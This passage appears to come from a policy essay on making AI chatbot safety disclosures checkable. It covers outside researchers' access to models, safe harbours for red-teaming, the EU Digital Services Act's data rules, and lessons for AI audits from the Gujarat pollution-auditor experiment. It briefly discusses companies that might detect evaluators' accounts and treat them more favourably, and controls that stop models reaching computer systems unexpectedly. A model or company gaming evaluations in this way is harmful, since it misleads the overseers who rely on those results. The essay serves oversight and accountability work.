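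Most chatbots have no regulator to approve such a plan, but a deployer could still publish one. The deployer might promise to run its registered crisis test on every new model, release the model only if sensitivity is at least 90% at every conversation length, and restore the old version if confirmed failures double. The pass mark should be fixed, so that small declines from version to version can't add up. A charity that rents its model can keep these promises only if the developer warns it of changes and leaves the old version running long enough for the charity to finish the test.

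## Checking disclosures and deciding what may be withheld

A deployer's promise to restore the old version if confirmed failures double is worth little if nobody else can check how the deployer counts failures. The labels, registry entries and summaries that a company writes about its own product are also worth little if nobody else can check them.

A disclosure can mislead by being false, as when a company measures its crisis banner's sensitivity at 80% and publishes 90%. It can also be true but incomplete, as when the company measures 90% in short conversations and 70% in long ones but publishes only the first figure. Outside researchers can often expose a false figure by running the test themselves. Finding a result the company left out usually requires looking at its internal records. An auditor can do that if the company agrees, and a regulator with the right powers can do it without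 the company's consent.

### Access for outside researchers

A test of 100 cases can be enough to catch an overstated figure. Suppose the company claims that its banner appears in 90% of cases, but the true figure is 80%. A researcher who tried 100 cases would have about an 87% chance of seeing the banner in 84 or fewer. If the company's claim were true, the chance of that result would be only 4%. But this works only if her cases are like the company's. If she wrote her own, the company could reply that they were harder, so she needs its cases or a fair sample of them.

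Researchers can already test a good deal with ordinary access. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user with suicidal thoughts turns down a referral to help. Its supplement lists each model's version and date and includes the script and prompts, and the transcripts are available on request. Another team could therefore repeat the test, which is seldom possible with the self-harm results in a system card.

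A chatbot can change while someone is testing it, though. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers update models during evaluations, which invalidates the earlier results, and that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded. A company could prevent this by keeping each version unchanged and available to researchers for some months after release.

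Researchers also need to know which safeguard acted. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a chatbot doesn't answer, outsiders can't tell whether a filter caught the message, the model declined or the interface cut the answer short. A charity thinking of renting the model would want to know, because the filter might not come with it.

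If a company knows which accounts researchers use for testing, it can treat them better than ordinary ones, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when the software detected a test. But if it doesn't know, a researcher who poses as a suicidal user fifty times may lose her account, or a human reviewer may send the police to her office. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits authorise researchers' accounts. Such a body could keep the list secret and let the company's system check it only when the company was about to suspend an account or call for help. The check would be automatic, so it wouldn't delay the response to a real emergency.

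To study how safeguards work in real use, researchers need real conversations. Users can donate their own, as 1,252 ChatGPT users did, or the company can remove names and let researchers study the conversations on its computers. Removing names isn't always enough, because a user who mentions her illness, job and town may still be easy to recognise. Researchers could instead send the company a program that analyses the conversations and returns only totals, although someone would have to check that the company ran it on all the data.

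How much access outside evaluators need depends on the question they are trying to answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded levels of access. The highest gives evaluators access to the model's internal workings, full access to its filters and more than 20 working days. The paper deals with dangers such as weapons, and describes the next level down as clearly feasible for the leading companies today. A test of a crisis banner rarely needs access to the model's internal workings, but the filter's scores would show whether a missed case fell just short of triggering the banner or was scored as no danger at all.

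Companies run access programmes for researchers, and some offer credits for using their models in safety research. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers who depend on a company's resources may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk. A researcher who has published an embarrassing result may also need the same company's help to check whether it has fixed the problem. The paper argues that evaluators are independent only if they can publish freely, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep doing so over time.

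Their example from Kenya shows how people can take part in a test without having that control. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks on fraud and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of the Kenyans running a model. That doesn't prove they couldn't have. But if the people who speak a language can't run the tests, it is hard to see who will notice when a safeguard stops working in that language.

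### A legal safe harbour

Researchers who test a model may also be breaking the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws in their models. The terms discourage misuse, but they also let a company close the account of someone testing whether its chatbot gives children instructions for self-harm. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

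Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed its published rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research, or at least to give them a transparent way to appeal. The technical safe harbour may matter more, since losing an account can end several projects at once.

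The evidence that fear holds research back comes mostly from informal discussions among Longpre's team and their colleagues, who describe people choosing safer topics or sharing findings only with friends. These accounts are plausible, but we can't tell from them how much research was never done.

One objection to a safe harbour is that anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. Having universities approve accounts would prevent much of this, and the safe harbour can exclude people who harm others or publish a dangerous flaw before the company has had time to repair it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want governments and developers to protect researchers and auditors only if they follow established good practice.

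Safe harbours protect outside testers but don't oblige a company to hand over anything. European law now goes further for one chatbot.

### The EU's rules on data access

*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on August 31, 2026. The designation places ChatGPT under the law's strictest rules. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that ChatGPT had 159 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

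The DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data from services of this size. They must be studying systemic risks in the EU, or whether a company's protections against those risks work. Systemic risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A national regulator approves them and sends the request to the company. If the company objects that sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security, it has to propose another way of meeting the request.

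A researcher could use this to ask how often ChatGPT's crisis banner appears in each EU language. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to provide the conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions only over the coming months. The size threshold also excludes a counselling app with 100,000 users, however vulnerable those users are.

### An experiment with auditors

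Companies of any size can hire an auditor to check private records and publish a conclusion. But the auditor has a conflict of interest, because its client is the company it is examining. The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure the pollution. The rules sensibly limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required firms to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator decertify auditors who cheated. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than an honest audit usually cost, so some auditors had presumably stopped taking all the readings.

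Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee that covered the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
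- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the real level was. They falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to do so. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

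Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this. Capping the most extreme readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants faced the greatest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly, because Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

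The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a common pool would work without random assignment, because plants could still seek out a lenient auditor. The regulator made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

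### Auditing chatbot companies

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But the arrangement they studied, in which companies pay their own auditors, is common, and AI companies are adopting it. The DSA requires services like ChatGPT to have a yearly independent audit at the company's expense. It bars auditors who have recently sold the company other services and limits how many years an auditor can stay. Gujarat's rules also limited how long an auditor could stay, but they didn't keep auditors honest. Adam's Law, California's statute on children's chatbots, also leaves companies to commission their own audits.

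*Outsider Oversight* (2022) applied the Gujarat result to AI audits and criticised a New York City proposal that required an "independent auditor" for hiring software without explaining how to select one. A regulator who copied the experiment would charge each deployer a fee based on its revenue and assign auditors at random from those qualified to test the kind of advice its chatbot gives. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the chatbot. If an auditor falsified ten results, the second team would have an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10).

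Two clinicians may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was safe, whereas two engineers testing the same effluent should get similar numbers. If auditors earned bonuses for agreeing with the second team, they might start guessing how it would judge an answer. Bonuses would work better for results that software can record, such as whether a banner appeared.

There may also be too few auditors to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of them work on weapons, cyberattacks or deception, and have no particular knowledge of medicine or debt. Brundage and colleagues list a pool run by regulators, an industry levy and payment by insurers as possible ways to fund audits, but recommend none because there is so little evidence.

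Readers of an audit need to know what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. So even a good audit today can't guarantee that a company has disclosed everything. An audit's conclusions should also expire when the company changes anything they depend on.

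In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House said they will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

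If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, even excellent auditors will have the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's auditors did. They also may not examine advice at all. The internal controls that the White House described are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is important but unrelated to whether a model's advice misses a heart attack. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws on the largest models leave out harms such as emotional dependence and self-harm, and that company policies cover them only in part. An auditor who checked a company against only those laws and policies could skip the crisis banner.

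The public must also be able to read the standard that an auditor or government applies. In a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), groups working on AI policy asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework that the federal government uses to review the most advanced models. The administration had kept it confidential. A parent who heard that a chatbot had passed a review under secret criteria would not know whether it was safe for her son.

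### Regulators and penalties

Regulators can demand records that a company would not show a researcher. Under the DSA, the European Commission can inspect a company's premises and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, or up to 1% for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Covering incomplete information is useful because a rule against only false statements would not catch a company that published a good result and withheld a bad one.

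How well a fine deters a company depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the fine. Suppose a company would gain $2 million by hiding a failure, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. The fine has to exceed $10 million ($2 million ÷ 0.2) before the company can expect to lose money by hiding the failure. If better inspections raised the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough. If the regulator never imposes fines, as with the FDA's recent record on missing trial results, the amount set in law hardly matters.

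A regulator can raise the chance of detecting omitted tests, at little expense, by making somebody personally responsible for the disclosure. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A deployer could have a named executive sign a statement that its disclosure lists every test of a safeguard. Prison seems excessive for omitting a test, but few executives would sign the statement without asking their staff whether it was true.

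Regulators usually have too few staff to test many products themselves, so they will depend on researchers and auditors to tell them where to look. Auditors in turn depend on regulators to act on their findings. In Gujarat, honest audit reports reduced pollution at plants that expected to be punished, and Duflo and colleagues expected plants to respond only if an honest report would cost them more than cleaning up. Audits of chatbots are likewise unlikely to improve safety if the regulator doesn't act on them.

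### What companies may withhold

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details about their safeguards, but these reasons rarely justify withholding everything. The table separates what a company can make public from what it should show only to an auditor or regulator.

| Reason to withhold | What the company can still publish | What only an auditor or regulator should see |
|---|---|---|
| The details would help people defeat a safeguard | The failure rate, the kind of harm and the date of the repair | The inputs that cause the failure |
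| Test questions would leak into training | The number of cases, who wrote them, the scoring rules and some retired examples | The questions still in use |
| Users' privacy | Rates and totals for large groups | Real conversations, and figures for very small groups |
| Trade secrets | The results, the number of cases and the version tested | Training methods and the design of filters |
| Fear of lawsuits | The failures found and how long each repair took | Unfinished investigations, for a fixed period |

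Teenagers have a motive to get past an age check, so a company shouldn't publish the signals the check relies on. It can still tell parents how often the check misclassifies a child as an adult. Secrecy about a particular flaw should also have a time limit. Software security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar limit would stop companies from keeping flaws secret instead of fixing them.

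Leaked test questions are a problem for outside evaluators as well as companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers often decline to promise not to train on the material evaluators use, so a researcher who tests a chatbot may be giving the developer her questions to train on. Developers should have to make that promise before they can publish the results. A company could also release, say, 20 of its 400 questions each year so that readers could judge whether the test was realistic, and replace them with new ones. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers who can't publish their data to offer alternatives, such as representative samples or controlled access, and to state what limits remain.

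Privacy is the best reason to withhold conversations, but it is a poor reason to withhold statistics. Reporting that the banner missed 1,500 people identifies nobody. A very small count might identify someone, such as one 13-year-old in a village in Wyoming, but deployers can merge small groups or leave out small numbers, as statistical agencies do. An auditor will sometimes have to read real messages to check how the company classified them, and the company should tell users this in its privacy policy before they type anything.

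Trade secrets are the easiest to handle, because the public needs to know how well a safeguard works more than how it is designed. A company's claim of secrecy becomes doubtful when it covers the safeguard's results. A bad score may hurt sales, as a bad hygiene grade does for a restaurant, but disclosure is partly meant to reduce sales of unsafe products.

In each case, the company should disclose that it has withheld something. An entry might read, "We have withheld two results on our age check because the details could help children get around it. Our auditor has read them and agrees." Without such an entry, readers can't tell whether the company kept a test secret or never ran it. The auditor's agreement matters because a company could otherwise call any embarrassing result a security risk. As a precedent, Brundage and colleagues report that METR, an evaluation group, read the unredacted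 version of a company's safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

### Lawsuits and the incentive to test

Fear of lawsuits is a harder reason to deal with because it can discourage a company from testing at all. One company might test its crisis banner, find that it misses 30% of suicidal users in long conversations, and publish the figure, while another never tests long conversations. If a user of each product dies, the first family's lawyer can show that the company knew about the danger, but the second company can say it didn't know. A disclosure rule that applied only to tests a company had chosen to run would give companies more reason not to test.

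Companies are unlikely to admit that they avoid testing for this reason, so it is hard to establish how often they do. The simplest remedy is to require the test. The second company would then be breaking the law by not testing, and the family could use the missing test against it.

A legislature could also protect companies that behave well, but it should do so narrowly. American federal courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies won't hesitate to make repairs. That rule doesn't cover tests done before the accident. A new law could go a little further and waive fines for a failure that a company found itself, reported promptly and repaired on time, while leaving injured people free to sue for their losses.

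Full immunity would be a mistake. Lawsuits compensate people and reveal facts that no disclosure rule has yet produced. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, for example, made public how many messages OpenAI's systems had flagged in his conversations. If publishing a failure rate protected against every later claim, a company could publish a terrible rate, leave the banner broken and be safer in court than before.
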